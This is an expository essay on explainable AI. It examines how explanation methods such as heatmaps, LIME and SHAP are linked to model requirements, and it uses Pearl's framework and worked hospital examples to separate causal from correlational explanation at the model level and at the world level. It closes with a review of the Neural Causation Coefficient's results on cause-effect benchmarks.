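# Causal explanation methods in machine learning and the link between explanations and requirements

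## How does an explanation get linked to a requirement?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Many current models, especially deep neural networks, compute their outputs from millions of numerical parameters, and a person who reads those parameters learns almost nothing about why the model rejected a loan application, for example. XAI researchers therefore build explanation methods, which are procedures that take facts about a model, often together with one particular input, and return something a person can inspect, such as a coloured map laid over an image or a list of weights.

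Developers and auditors want such outputs mostly as evidence that a model meets or fails a requirement. Engineers distinguish functional requirements, which concern whether a system gives the right output, from non-functional requirements, which concern how it does its task. A classifier that labels photographs of birds correctly meets its functional requirement, but it may still fail when the lighting changes, or recognise chickens only by the farmyard behind them. Test accuracy alone can miss such faults, so people also check for them by reading the output of an explanation method.

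*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri et al., 2021) gives an unusually explicit account of that reading. It argues that XAI papers each use "explanation" and "interpretation" in their own sense, so their results can't be compared. As a warning, it cites research on adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that make a classifier go wrong). Researchers in that field proposed many defences before agreeing on what counted as an attack, and others quickly showed that many of those defences were ineffective.

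### From a task to a verdict

The scheme starts with what the task description leaves out. Someone who asks for a chicken detector has a rich idea of what a chicken is, but the training data is only a set of labeled images, each an array of numbers between 0 and 255. The training procedure rewards the correct label, with no term for beaks and no penalty for relying on the farmyard in the background.

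For the functional part of the task, people conventionally take the class with the largest output score as the network's prediction. Palacio and colleagues treat even this as an interpretation, because "the largest entry in a vector" and "the model predicts chicken" are different statements that someone had to link. The unwritten, non-functional part usually has no settled convention, so whoever offers an explanation has to supply one.

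Their vocabulary has four pieces. The *explanandum* is what the method describes, and it has to consist of plain facts about the model, such as its parameters or the value of a gradient. *Explanation* is the process of describing those facts so that a human being better understands something related to them. The *explanans* is the output of that process. *Interpretation* is the assignment of meaning to the output, and it connects the output to a requirement. (If another machine consumes the output, with no human involved, Palacio and colleagues no longer count the process as explanation and call it part of a verification system.)

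Suppose an auditor must check that a classifier uses the animal and not the background. She picks a photograph *x* of a chicken with its correct label *y*. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output *f(x)* is, and she computes its gradient ∂*L*(*f(x)*, *y*)/∂*x*. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value changed very slightly. Barring bugs, these numbers are beyond dispute, and they are the explanandum, the thing to be explained.

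The method then colours each number by its size, red for large and blue for small, and lays the colours over the photograph. The resulting heatmap is the explanans. By itself, it shows only where the gradient is large. To read it, the auditor needs a colour key, which can be any key that everyone agrees on. She also needs a much stronger interpretation, namely that red on the chicken's beak shows that the network detects the beak and associates it with the class "chicken". Palacio and colleagues use almost this example. The auditor needs this second interpretation before she can write that the classifier meets the requirement.

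A toy example shows why this link matters. Suppose a classifier's score for "chicken" is min(*g*, 1) + *b*, where *g* measures the grass in the background and *b* the beak. In a photograph with *g* = 3 and *b* = 1, the score is 2. Because *g* is far above the cap of 1, a slight change in the grass doesn't affect the score. The gradient for grass is therefore zero, and the heatmap highlights only the beak. Removing the grass entirely, however, halves the score to 1. The numbers behind the heatmap and its colour key are correct, but the conclusion that the classifier ignores the background is wrong.

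Palacio and colleagues say that interpretations are valid as long as their statements cohere. That test is too weak, since the auditor's mistaken reading is also coherent. They add that people may contest an assigned meaning, as scientists try to falsify any other statement, and they advise researchers to write down the requirement as a falsifiable hypothesis before they start on the explanation. This advice is more useful than the coherence test, because an auditor who had written "removing the background will leave the score unchanged" would have known which experiment to run.

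Researchers often don't link their explanations to a requirement. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) criticise papers that present heatmaps as explanations without stating their purpose, and that invite readers to trust a model because the heatmap seems to highlight what a person would look at. They distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. For example, a heatmap centred on the beak can be a good justification for labelling an image as a bird, whether or not the beak affected the output.

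### What, how and why

To make methods comparable, Palacio and colleagues ask three questions of each. The "what" is the pair of domains the method translates between, meaning the kind of facts it takes in and the kind of output it returns. The "how" is the procedure that gets from one to the other. This is separate from how the model reaches its prediction, which XAI methods are supposed to explain. The "why" belongs to the interpretation. The causal link supplies it if the assigned meaning is causal, but it falls outside the interpretation's scope if the meaning is only a correlation.

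They then apply the questions to three methods. LIME feeds a model many altered copies of one input, records the predictions, and fits a simple linear model that approximates the original near that input. SHAP works similarly but constrains the fit so that the weights become Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payout among players according to their contributions. MDNet is a neural network for diagnosing bladder cancer. It writes a diagnosis and, for each word, produces a map of the image regions it weighted while generating that word.

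| | LIME | SHAP | MDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | An input and the model's prediction | An input and the model's prediction | The network's internal activations |
| What comes out | Weights of a linear model | Weights of a linear model | A 14 × 14 grid of weights for each word |
| How | Alter the input, query the model, fit a linear stand-in | The same, with constraints that single out one solution | Train an attention module together with the classifier |
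| Why: causal reading | None | None | None |
| Why: non-causal reading | Local influence of each feature | Average contribution of each feature | Where the model attends as it generates a word |

The row for causal readings is entirely blank. Palacio and colleagues raise two objections to LIME and SHAP. The altered inputs can be unlike anything in the data the model learned from, and a linear stand-in never matches the original model exactly, so its weights describe the stand-in rather than the model. They criticize MDNet by pointing to a dispute over whether the mechanism called "attention" corresponds to attention in the everyday sense.

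The verdict on LIME and SHAP is less certain than it appears in the table. Both methods change an input and record how the model responds, which Palacio and colleagues describe as "counterfactual analysis". Their objections concern the quality of the resulting evidence. Whether that evidence is causal depends on what "causal" means, and they do not define it.

### One sentence about causal theory

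They make their claim for causal methods in the passage on the "why". When an explanation method already rests on causal theory, they write, the assigned meaning "will be more direct and therefore, more likely to withstand scientific scrutiny". The assigned meaning is their term for the link between the explanans and the requirement, which can be functional or non-functional. They cite Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2017) on causal signals in images and Chang and colleagues (2019) on explaining image classifiers with generated counterfactuals.

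Palacio and colleagues give no argument or experiment to support the sentence. They also never apply their own scheme to a causal method, so readers have no filled-in causal row to compare with the three blank ones.

It is unclear what "direct" means in the sentence about causal theory. Elsewhere, the paper uses the word for access to a model's internals, stating that a method with access to activations supplies much more direct evidence of the decision process than one that uses only inputs and outputs. But MDNet has that access, and the paper does not credit it with a causal reading, so the word must mean something else in the sentence about causal theory.

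One charitable reconstruction uses the auditor's case. She requires the score to depend on the animal and not on the background. A method that swaps the background and reports the change in the score measures its dependence on the background. In the toy example, it would report the drop from 2 to 1 that the gradient missed. She needs fewer assumptions to judge from this output whether the requirement is met, and in that sense the link is more direct.

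Read this way, the claim is plausible for requirements about dependence but doesn't cover other requirements. The inference marked by "therefore" is weaker. Making fewer assumptions leaves fewer that could be wrong, but one wrong assumption is enough to undermine an explanation, and replacing a background requires choosing what to put in its place. Whether causal readings survive scrutiny more often is an empirical question, and Palacio and colleagues present no data on it.

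The paper also holds that not everyone needs a causal reading. It agrees with those who say explanations can answer non-causal questions, and right after the sentence on causal theory it says that the "why" is not mandatory. In its example, someone who discovers that a model is unfair can keep it out of a high-stakes setting without knowing the cause. If a lender's rule demands equal approval rates for two groups, comparing the two rates is enough to show whether the model complies, though not what to repair.

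### Two uses of "explanans"

The terms *explanandum* and *explanans* come from the philosophy of science, which uses them slightly differently from the Handbook. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, illustrates the usual sense with a window that shattered because someone threw a rock at it. The shattering is the explanandum, and the answer to why it happened is the explanans, the thing "doing the explanatory work". This answer cites a cause, but Räz adds that other explanations are statistical, structural or mathematical.

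Philosophers, then, call something an explanation only if it succeeds in explaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Explanation*, most models of explanation allow a set of claims to be true, accurate and well supported and still explain nothing. Palacio and colleagues, however, use "explanans" for whatever the method outputs. Their fuller definition of explanation does contain a success condition, since the process must help a human being understand something. But the person may come to understand only where the gradient is large, which can leave the classification as puzzling as before.

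The two usages also assign the roles differently in the same case. In the typical setting of saliency maps, which include gradient heatmaps, Räz treats the prediction as the explanandum (the thing to be explained) and the trained model as the explanans (the thing that explains it). In the Handbook's gradient example, the explanandum is a set of facts about the model, and the explanans is the heatmap that describes them. So an engineer who says "here is the explanans" may mean what produced the output, or only a picture of some numbers. An auditor who mistakes such a picture for what produced the output has skipped the interpretation without noticing.

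Palacio and colleagues come close to this mistake when they discuss fidelity, the requirement that an explanation preserve the relevant information about a model. They say their framework guarantees fidelity because an explanation applies a well-defined function to true facts. This guarantees very little, because a function that turns every gradient into the same grey square is also well defined, and it discards everything the auditor wanted to know. If "explanans" just means output, its fidelity must be measured case by case.

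### What later researchers did with the scheme

The most direct continuation of the Handbook's scheme is about measurement. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews metrics for evaluating explanations without human test subjects. It covers 362 publications that proposed such a metric or a variant of one, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. The review takes its terms from the Handbook, but Lucieri and Andreas Dengel co-wrote both papers, so the shared terms are little evidence of independent uptake. The review does develop the scheme substantially.

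The review turns the step from explanans to interpretation into two sets of criteria. Five are technical:

- coverage (every case gets an output)
- fidelity (the output reflects the model's true reasoning)
- continuity (similar cases get similar outputs)
- consistency (repeated runs agree)
- efficiency

Two more properties, parsimony (brevity) and plausibility (agreement with human expectations), concern the human reader. Fidelity, which the Handbook guaranteed by definition, now has the most metrics of any property, with 18 groups of metrics measuring it directly and 3 in part. The review reports no agreed way to quantify it.

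Dembinsky and colleagues also show why looking at a heatmap cannot replace these tests. When the red falls on the animal, the model and the method may both be sound, or both may be flawed, with the method's error hiding the model's. When the red falls on the background, either the model is flawed and the method shows this correctly, or the model is sound and the method is flawed. In both cases, the heatmap looks the same under either possibility. The plausibility criterion does not help, because it favors red on the animal whether the model and method are both sound or both flawed.

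The seven criteria include neither causal grounding nor fairness. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude fairness because it is a property of the model's behaviour, whereas they evaluate explanations. This boundary is sensible, but it means that the metrics assess the method's output and how easily a person can understand it, not the inference from that output to a claim such as "this classifier ignores the background". An explanans could score well on all seven criteria and still leave an auditor unsure whether her requirement holds.

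*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, August 2026), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, approaches the problem from requirements engineering. It does not cite the Handbook, so it is parallel work. Whereas the Handbook uses an explanation as evidence about some other property, such as fairness, Leue and colleagues treat explainability itself as a property that a system should have, and ask what it takes to build it in.

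They first merge earlier definitions into one, in which an explanation is information that contributes to a person's understanding of an explanandum, in a given context and for a given goal. They then draw nine requirements from the literature and group them under explainability. One is correctness, which requires that an explanation be deducible from provably correct models of the system and its context. Another, goodness, combines correctness with measurable help to the person's understanding. Finally, they add both to the definition, so that an explanation becomes "provably correct information" that measurably contributes to understanding.

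This brings the word "explanation" back close to philosophers' usage, in which an explanation has to succeed. Leue and colleagues would not count a misleading heatmap as an explanation, whereas Palacio and colleagues would still call it an explanans. The support for the change is thin, consisting of a qualitative reading of selected literature and two invented traffic scenarios. In one scenario, an ambulance driver asks a traffic-control system for a safe route through a junction and plainly needs the answer to be true. Leue and colleagues concede that an explanation does not strictly have to be good, and that models of a system's context always idealise.

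Their standard is also easier to meet for a coffee machine, their running example, than for a trained image classifier. An engineer who knows every weight and equation of a network can prove that a gradient has a certain value, but she cannot prove from the same facts that the network uses the chicken until somebody defines "uses".

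## What makes an explanation causal rather than correlational?

The claim that a network uses the chicken in a photograph is causal, because it means that changing the chicken would change the output. A correlational claim is the weaker claim that two things tend to occur together, as chickens and the label "chicken" do for any accurate classifier, even one that relies entirely on the farmyard. Palacio and colleagues leave "causal" undefined, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of an exact notation for it from the 1990s onwards. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) builds up that notation from first principles.

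### A hospital with two scanners

Suppose a hospital has two kinds of chest scanner: a fixed machine in the radiology department, and a portable one that staff wheel to the bedside of patients who are too ill to move. Three invented facts describe its patients:

- Severity *U* is 1 for a severely ill patient and 0 otherwise, and each value has probability 0.5.
- Scanner type *S* is 1 for a portable scan and 0 for a fixed one, and it equals *U* with probability 0.9.
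- Disease *D* is 1 if the patient has a certain lung disease. This has probability 0.8 if *U* = 1 and 0.2 if *U* = 0.

These facts make up a structural causal model. Such a model has a set of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over outside influences, which nothing in the model determines. Severity and chance events, such as whether a portable scanner was free, are outside influences here. Unlike ordinary equations, structural equations have a direction. The equation for *D* contains *U* but not *S*, so the scanner does not cause the disease in this hospital.

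A doctor who looks through the records will still find scan type and disease closely linked. Of the patients with a portable scan, 90% are severely ill, so the share with the disease is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Of those with a fixed scan, only 10% are severely ill, so the share is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. In symbols, P(*D* = 1 | *S* = 1) = 0.74 and P(*D* = 1 | *S* = 0) = 0.26, where the bar means "among patients for whom".

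Suppose the hospital orders portable scans for everyone. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, and Pearl writes it do(*S* = 1). We compute its effect by replacing the equation for *S* with the constant 1 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Half the patients are severely ill, as before, so P(*D* = 1 | do(*S* = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Ordering fixed scans for everyone also gives 0.5. The whole gap between 0.74 and 0.26 therefore comes from severity, which is a confounder, a common cause of both the choice of scanner and the disease.

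A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. For example, a patient had a portable scan and has the disease. To work out whether she would still have it if staff had used the fixed machine, we change only her scanner and keep everything about her that came from outside the model the same. She would still have the disease, because it doesn't depend on the scanner.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

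Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association (what do I learn about *D* from seeing *S*?), intervention (what happens to *D* if I set *S*?) and counterfactual (what would *D* have been in this case, had *S* been different?). The answers at each level can be very different for the same facts, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with an invented drug.

In one example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most of the resistant patients and none of the others have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug raises the survival rate of resistant patients from 70% to 100% and lowers everyone else's from 30% to zero. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to help. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

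Counterfactual analysis shows that the doctors were right to withhold the drug from nearly all the untreated patients. Of those who died, only about 2% would have lived with the drug, and of those who survived, only about 11% would still have survived with it. Someone who knew only the effect of treating everybody would have banned the drug, and resistant patients would have lost its benefit.

All of these figures came from a model with known equations. In practice people usually have only data, and data from one level generally aren't enough to answer questions at the levels above it. Suppose the doctor has scanner and disease records for a million patients, but nobody wrote down how ill they were. A second model fits those records perfectly. In it, staff choose the scanner by tossing a coin, and the scanner itself affects the disease, which has probability 0.74 after a portable scan and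 0.26 after a fixed one. Under do(*S* = 1), the disease rate is 0.5 in the original model and 0.74 in the second. Records from another million patients would not show which model is right, because both models produce the same records. The doctor can reject the second model because she knows from other sources that scanners don't give people lung disease.

Experiments similarly cannot answer every counterfactual question. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a randomised trial in which half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive. The treatment might have no effect, or half the population might survive only with it and the other half only without it. The trial would give the same result in both cases, but a treated patient who died would have died without the treatment in the first case and survived without it in the second. A court therefore could not determine from the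 trial, however large, whether the treatment killed that patient.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model there is another with the same associations but different effects of interventions. They also prove that, for almost all models, knowing the result of every possible intervention still leaves some counterfactuals undecided. "Almost all" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, for instance where one variable completely determines another, and trained models are often of this sort.

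### Estimands and identification

Causal conclusions require assumptions as well as data. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) treat this need for assumptions as part of what separates the field from the study of associations. The estimand is the exact quantity someone wants to know, defined independently of any method for computing it. In the hospital example, it might be the disease rate under do(*S* = 1) minus the rate under do(*S* = 0). Identification means showing that the data and assumptions together determine the estimand's value, so that every model compatible with both gives the same answer.

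With records of *S* and *D* only, the estimand is not identified, because it is 0 in the original model and 0.48 in the rival. Suppose the hospital also recorded severity, and the doctor is willing to assume that severity is the only common cause of *S* and *D* and that the disease does not itself influence the choice of scanner. She can then compare like with like:

P(*D* = 1 | do(*S* = 1)) = P(*D* = 1 | *S* = 1, *U* = 1) × P(*U* = 1) + P(*D* = 1 | *S* = 1, *U* = 0) × P(*U* = 0)

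Every term on the right-hand side is in the records, and the sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The same sum for fixed scans is also 0.5, so the estimand is zero. If there were another common cause that nobody recorded, the same calculation would still be possible, but its answer could be wrong.

Software can propose a causal diagram from data, but the diagram is a hypothesis to test. Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* reviews several methods for doing this. Some start by linking every pair of variables and then remove the links that statistical tests of independence don't support. With only two variables, such tests can't show which one influences the other. Another method, by Kalainathan and colleagues (2018), trains neural networks to generate data according to different candidate structures, and keeps the structure whose output another network is least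 able to distinguish from the real data. It found one true causal arrow in 54 of 100 runs and the reverse arrow in 35. It also found one false arrow in 95 runs.

Even with the right diagram, an ordinary predictive model tends to give a biased estimate of an effect, because it leaves out how the confounders influence the treatment. Buijsman describes a remedy called double machine learning, in which one model predicts the treatment from the confounders and another predicts the outcome from them. The analyst then checks how far the unpredicted part of the treatment accounts for the unpredicted part of the outcome. This improves the estimate, but it assumes the diagram is correct.

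Stating the estimand, the effect to be estimated, matters as much as estimating it well. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reported on a model that predicted the risk of death for patients arriving at hospital with pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for those who also had asthma. The pattern in its data was real, because staff sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they received more treatment. This extra care is a mediator, a step between asthma and survival. Buijsman calls it a confounder, but a confounder has to influence both variables, and intensive care does not cause asthma. "The effect of asthma on death" therefore has two meanings. If it includes the care that asthmatic patients received because of their asthma, and everything else that followed from having asthma in that hospital, asthma may really have lowered the risk. If it means the effect with care held equal,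 asthma presumably raised the risk. Someone deciding whom to send to intensive care needs the second effect, and would do great harm by acting on the first.

### The barometer and the storm

Philosophers reached the same distinction by asking what an explanation has to contain. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, built his account on statistical relevance. An attribute is relevant to an outcome within a population if the outcome's probability among members with that attribute differs from its probability in the population as a whole. This handles a well-known puzzle about a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills do not explain why he did not become pregnant.

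A storm is more likely when a barometer's reading falls, so the reading is statistically relevant to the storm. But the reading does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Salmon's account addresses this by requiring us to split the population until no further attribute changes the probability. Once we split days by air pressure, the barometer reading makes no further difference. Scanner type likewise makes no further difference after a split by severity.

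The reply works only up to a point, because two opposite causal structures can share every relation of statistical relevance. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no variables in a chain. Suppose *X* is a coin toss, *Z* copies *X* with a 10% chance of error, and *Y* copies *Z* with the same chance of error. In the reversed chain, *Y* is the coin toss, *Z* copies *Y*, and *X* copies *Z*, with the same error rate at each step. Both chains produce the same distribution of data, but forcing *X* to "yes" makes *Y* "yes" 82% of the time in the forward chain and leaves it at 50% in the reversed one. Salmon later changed his account. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) lists a 1984 version in which whatever explains an event must be part of its causal history.

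The philosopher James Woodward instead explains causation in terms of interventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), he holds that *C* causes *E* if some possible intervention on *C* would change *E* or its probability. The intervention must be unconfounded and can affect *E* only through *C*. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand is a proper intervention on the reading, and no storm follows. Lowering the air pressure over the whole county would also move the needle, but it isn't a proper intervention because it could affect the storm without going through the reading.

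On this account, an explanation combines a true causal generalisation with the actual starting conditions. Together they must imply what happened and how it would have differed under other starting conditions. Woodward calls these "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and they cannot be answered from a correlation between barometers and storms. The account does not define causes in non-causal terms, because intervening is itself a way of causing something. This matters little to an auditor who only needs to know which experiment to run, though it may trouble a philosopher who wants to know what causation is.

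Generalisations also differ in the range of interventions under which they hold. Hooke's law correctly gives the force of a spring for moderate stretching but fails when the spring breaks. Woodward calls this range the generalisation's invariance. The heatmap in the toy chicken classifier was misleading because the generalisation "changing the grass does not change the score" was invariant only under small changes. The gradient did provide causal information about the model, but the auditor applied it to a much broader range of changes.

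### Is the question about the model or about the world?

An engineer at the hospital trains a model to predict the disease from scanner type alone. The model can at best reproduce the rates in the records, so it gives a score of 0.74 for a portable scan and 0.26 for a fixed one. If she changes the scanner entry in a record from "fixed" to "portable", the score rises from 0.26 to 0.74. By Woodward's test, scanner type causes the model's score, even though it doesn't cause the disease.

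"What effect does the scanner have?" can be a model-level question about what changes the trained model's output, or a world-level question about what causes what among the patients.

| | Model-level | World-level |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What would the score be if the scanner entry were different? | What would the patient's risk be if staff used the other scanner? |
| Estimand | Score for *S* = 1 minus score for *S* = 0 | Disease rate under do(*S* = 1) minus disease rate under do(*S* = 0) |
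| Value here | 0.48 | 0 |
| Direct experiment | Edit the entry and rerun the model | Assign scanners at random and diagnose the patients |

Requirements divide in the same way. "The model must not rely on the scanner type" is a model-level requirement. The engineer can test it by switching the scanner entry, and this model fails the test. The requirement matters because the link between scanner and disease lasts only as long as staff choose scanners as they do now. If the hospital moves to portable scans for everyone, the model will give every patient a 74% risk when only half of them have the disease.

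"Changing the scanner must change the patient's risk" is a world-level requirement. It matters if, for example, a manager sees scanner type at the top of a list of risk factors and proposes to protect patients by scanning them all on the fixed machine. This plan could be useless even if an explanation described the model's use of the scanner entry perfectly, because nothing inside the model determines whether changing the scanner changes a patient's risk. The opposite mismatch is also possible. A model that does not use smoking meets the requirement "must not rely on smoking", although smoking causes lung cancer.

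The confusion is easy to make when the explanation itself takes a causal form. Some methods extract a small set of structural equations from a neural network and check them by intervening on the network. Buijsman argues that applying such a method to the pneumonia model would yield a causal model in which asthma lowers the risk of death. This would correctly describe the predictor, but could kill people if used as medical advice.

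Palacio and colleagues' conclusion that LIME and SHAP have no causal interpretation is right at the world level, because both methods intervene only on the model. At the model level, however, their raw evidence is interventional, because they work by altering inputs.

In XAI, a counterfactual explanation is usually the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. In *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) warn that this is quite distinct from the causal meaning of "counterfactual". For example, such an explanation can correctly report that a patient's score would have been low with an altered scan, but this tells us nothing about her health.

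### Why it is easier to experiment on a model

Model-level questions are usually far easier to answer. An engineer can copy a patient's record, change one entry and run the model on both versions. If the model is frozen and has no random step, the changed entry is the only difference between the two runs, so no confounder can account for a difference in the scores. She can repeat this thousands of times in an afternoon without harming anyone. She can also measure the effect for an individual case, which a trial can't do because a patient can't go through the same period under both conditions. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that anyone who has the mechanisms themselves can compute any causal quantity by running them, and an engineer with a trained model has its mechanism.

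A causal explanation still requires an experiment, because logs of past predictions show only associations. If every patient over 70 in the logs had a portable scan and nobody else did, the logs cannot show whether the model responds to age or to the scanner. Editing a single record and rerunning the model may settle the question.

Interventions on the world are often slow or impossible. A trial needs willing participants and time for the outcome to appear, and its results are averages over groups. The scanner is one of the easier cases, because a hospital could choose the machine at random for patients well enough to use either. But researchers can't assign patients to have asthma or be severely ill, so they have to study those effects from records and defend their assumptions about confounders.

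Experiments on models can be hard to run or interpret. A company may refuse access to its model or update it between tests. Changing one entry can also create a record that no real patient could have, such as a pregnant man, and the model's response may be poor evidence of how it handles real patients' records. Buijsman hesitates to say that a model's input causes its output, because software is standardly classed as an abstract object. He makes an exception for a particular program running on a physical machine. He accepts that the output depends counterfactually on the input, which is all that the engineer's test requires.

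Intervening is harder in practice when the model works from the scan itself. The engineer can no longer switch scanner type as a single entry, because it shows up across thousands of pixels, in the contrast, the patient's posture and the markings at the edge of the picture. To intervene on it, she needs the image that the other machine would have taken of the same patient at the same moment. Running the model on that image still takes little compute, but producing the image requires world-level knowledge of how scanners affect images.

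## What do the two papers cited in support of causal explanation show?

Both papers that Palacio and colleagues cite for their claim about causal theory work with photographs, but one asks about the world and the other about a model. Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, use photographs to study which things in a scene bring about the presence of others. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, repaint parts of a photograph and record how a classifier responds. (The Handbook dates them 2017 and 2019, when they appeared at conferences.)

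### Cars, wheels and asphalt

Lopez-Paz and colleagues start from a picture of a car crossing a bridge. The bridge would still be there without the car, but the car could not stay where it is without the bridge. In this sense, the bridge causes the presence of the car, not the reverse.

Other pictures show cars driving under bridges, so the relation differs between scenes. The researchers therefore define causation between kinds of object by counting. Let *C(A, B)* be the number of images in which objects of kind *B* would disappear if one removed the objects of kind *A*. Then *A* causes the presence of *B* if *C(A, B)* is sufficiently larger than *C(B, A)*. They attribute these asymmetries to the "causal dispositions" of objects, such as a bridge's power to hold up a car. Their first hypothesis is that large image collections contain a statistical signal of these asymmetries.

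No image collection comes with labels for *C(A, B)*, so they tested this hypothesis indirectly. An image network computes hundreds of features, which are numbers that each tend to be high when a certain pattern is present, such as a wheel or a stretch of asphalt. For a given kind of object, say a car, they divide the features in two separate ways:

- An object feature responds mostly to what lies inside the box that people have drawn around the car, and a context feature to what lies outside it.
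- A causal feature stands for something that causes the car to be there, such as asphalt. An anticausal feature stands for something that the car's presence causes, such as wheels or a shadow.

Their second hypothesis is that object features tend to be anticausal, while context features have little or no connection with causal ones. Many effects of a car's presence are parts of the car, so they lie inside the box. The surroundings can contain both causes and effects of the car's presence, such as the road it drives on and the shadow it casts.

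Calling wheels an effect of a car stretches the word "effect". On Woodward's account, an intervention on the car must affect the wheels only through the car, but removing a car already involves removing its wheels. The relation between a whole and its parts differs from the relation between a drug and a recovery. A method that detected only part-whole relations would find something real about scenes, but it would not help much with causal questions like the one about the hospital's scanners.

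### How a scatterplot can show a direction

Data on two variables cannot show which one causes the other unless we assume something about the equations relating them. One common assumption is an additive-noise model, in which the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause.

Suppose *X* is the roll of a fair die and *Y* = *X* + *E*, where *E* is 0 or 1 according to a coin toss. The noise *E* has the same distribution whatever the roll. A backward model would instead make *X* a function of *Y* plus independent noise. But *X* must be 1 when *Y* is 1 and 6 when *Y* is 7, while it can be 3 or 4 when *Y* is 4. The noise would therefore depend on *Y*, so the backward model fails. Lopez-Paz and colleagues illustrate the same effect with continuous variables.

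Causal direction can be detectable even in data without noise. Let *X* be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let *Y* = *X*². Half of all the *Y* values then fall below 0.25, because the curve is flattest there. If *Y* were the cause, its values would be concentrated where the curve from *Y* to *X* is steepest. The method treats this odd coincidence as evidence against *Y* → *X*.

If the cause and the noise both follow a bell curve and the function is a straight line, a scatterplot can't show which variable is the cause, because the data fit both directions equally well. A correlation coefficient never shows direction, since the correlation of *X* with *Y* equals that of *Y* with *X*.

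The approach also assumes that no hidden common cause links the two variables. Lopez-Paz and colleagues write that accepting their assumptions "amounts to not believing in spurious correlations". In the hospital example, this would rule out severity as a common cause, even though severity produced the entire link between scanner and disease.

### The Neural Causation Coefficient

Rather than list such traces by hand, Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise them. Their Neural Causation Coefficient (NCC) takes a whole scatterplot of *m* points and returns a number between 0 and 1:

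NCC = ψ( (1/*m*) Σⱼ φ(*x*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ) )

A small network φ turns each point into a longer list of numbers. The method averages these lists over all points, so the result has the same length for any number of points and doesn't depend on their order. Another small network, ψ, takes the average and returns a value near 0 for *X* → *Y* or near 1 for *Y* → *X*.

Real pairs with a known direction are scarce, so the training data were artificial. For each scatterplot, a program drew values of the cause from a random mixture of one to five bell curves, then passed them through a random smooth curve and added noise whose spread varied along the curve to produce the effect. Each scatterplot went into the training set twice, the second time with its axes swapped and the opposite label.

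They then tested NCC on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a hand-collected set of one hundred real datasets whose causal direction is known. NCC got the direction right for 79% of them, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. Its score is well above the 50% expected from guessing, which is impressive for a network trained on no real data. Its lead over the earlier method is less certain, because with a hundred pairs the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

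Scores on this benchmark also depend on which pairs are used. The earlier method comes from *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference* (2015), where it scored 81.61% on 82 pairs. Its score fell to 75% when Lopez-Paz and colleagues reran it on a later version of the collection. More recent methods haven't scored steadily higher. *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023) reports 82% on 99 pairs, weighted to allow for related datasets. Two versions of a statistical test in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) score 54.1% and 66.3% on 98 pairs.

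Wu and Fukumizu (2020) report in *Causal Mosaic* that NCC did much worse in a later test, classifying only 56.9% of the Tübingen pairs correctly, or 51.8% with weighting. However, they trained it on the other real pairs in the collection, which has only about a hundred, and they think the most likely reason for the low score is a lack of training data. The result therefore does not refute the original 79%, but it suggests that NCC depends heavily on its artificial training set.

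This dependence matters because nobody knows how closely the artificial scatterplots resemble real ones. *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?* (2022) trained NCC on artificial data from several kinds of function and tested it on a kind left out of the training. Over five such tests, its accuracy ranged from 52.64% to 85.66% and averaged 71.16%.

In *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason by studying CSIvA, a newer network that also learns causal direction from artificial data. CSIvA made few errors when the test data came from the same kind of equations as the training data, but it did about as well as random guessing when the type of equation was new. Training on a mixture of equation types cut the error rate from about 50% to about 20%, which supports using a varied training set,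 as NCC does.

One experiment uses two models that produce the same distribution of data. In the first, *Y* is a straight-line function of *X* plus noise. In the second, *X* is a curved function of *Y* plus noise. A network trained only on the first model answered *X* → *Y*, and one trained only on the second answered *Y* → *X*. Because the data look the same in both cases, the direction came from the choice of training data. A network trained on equal numbers of examples from both could only guess.

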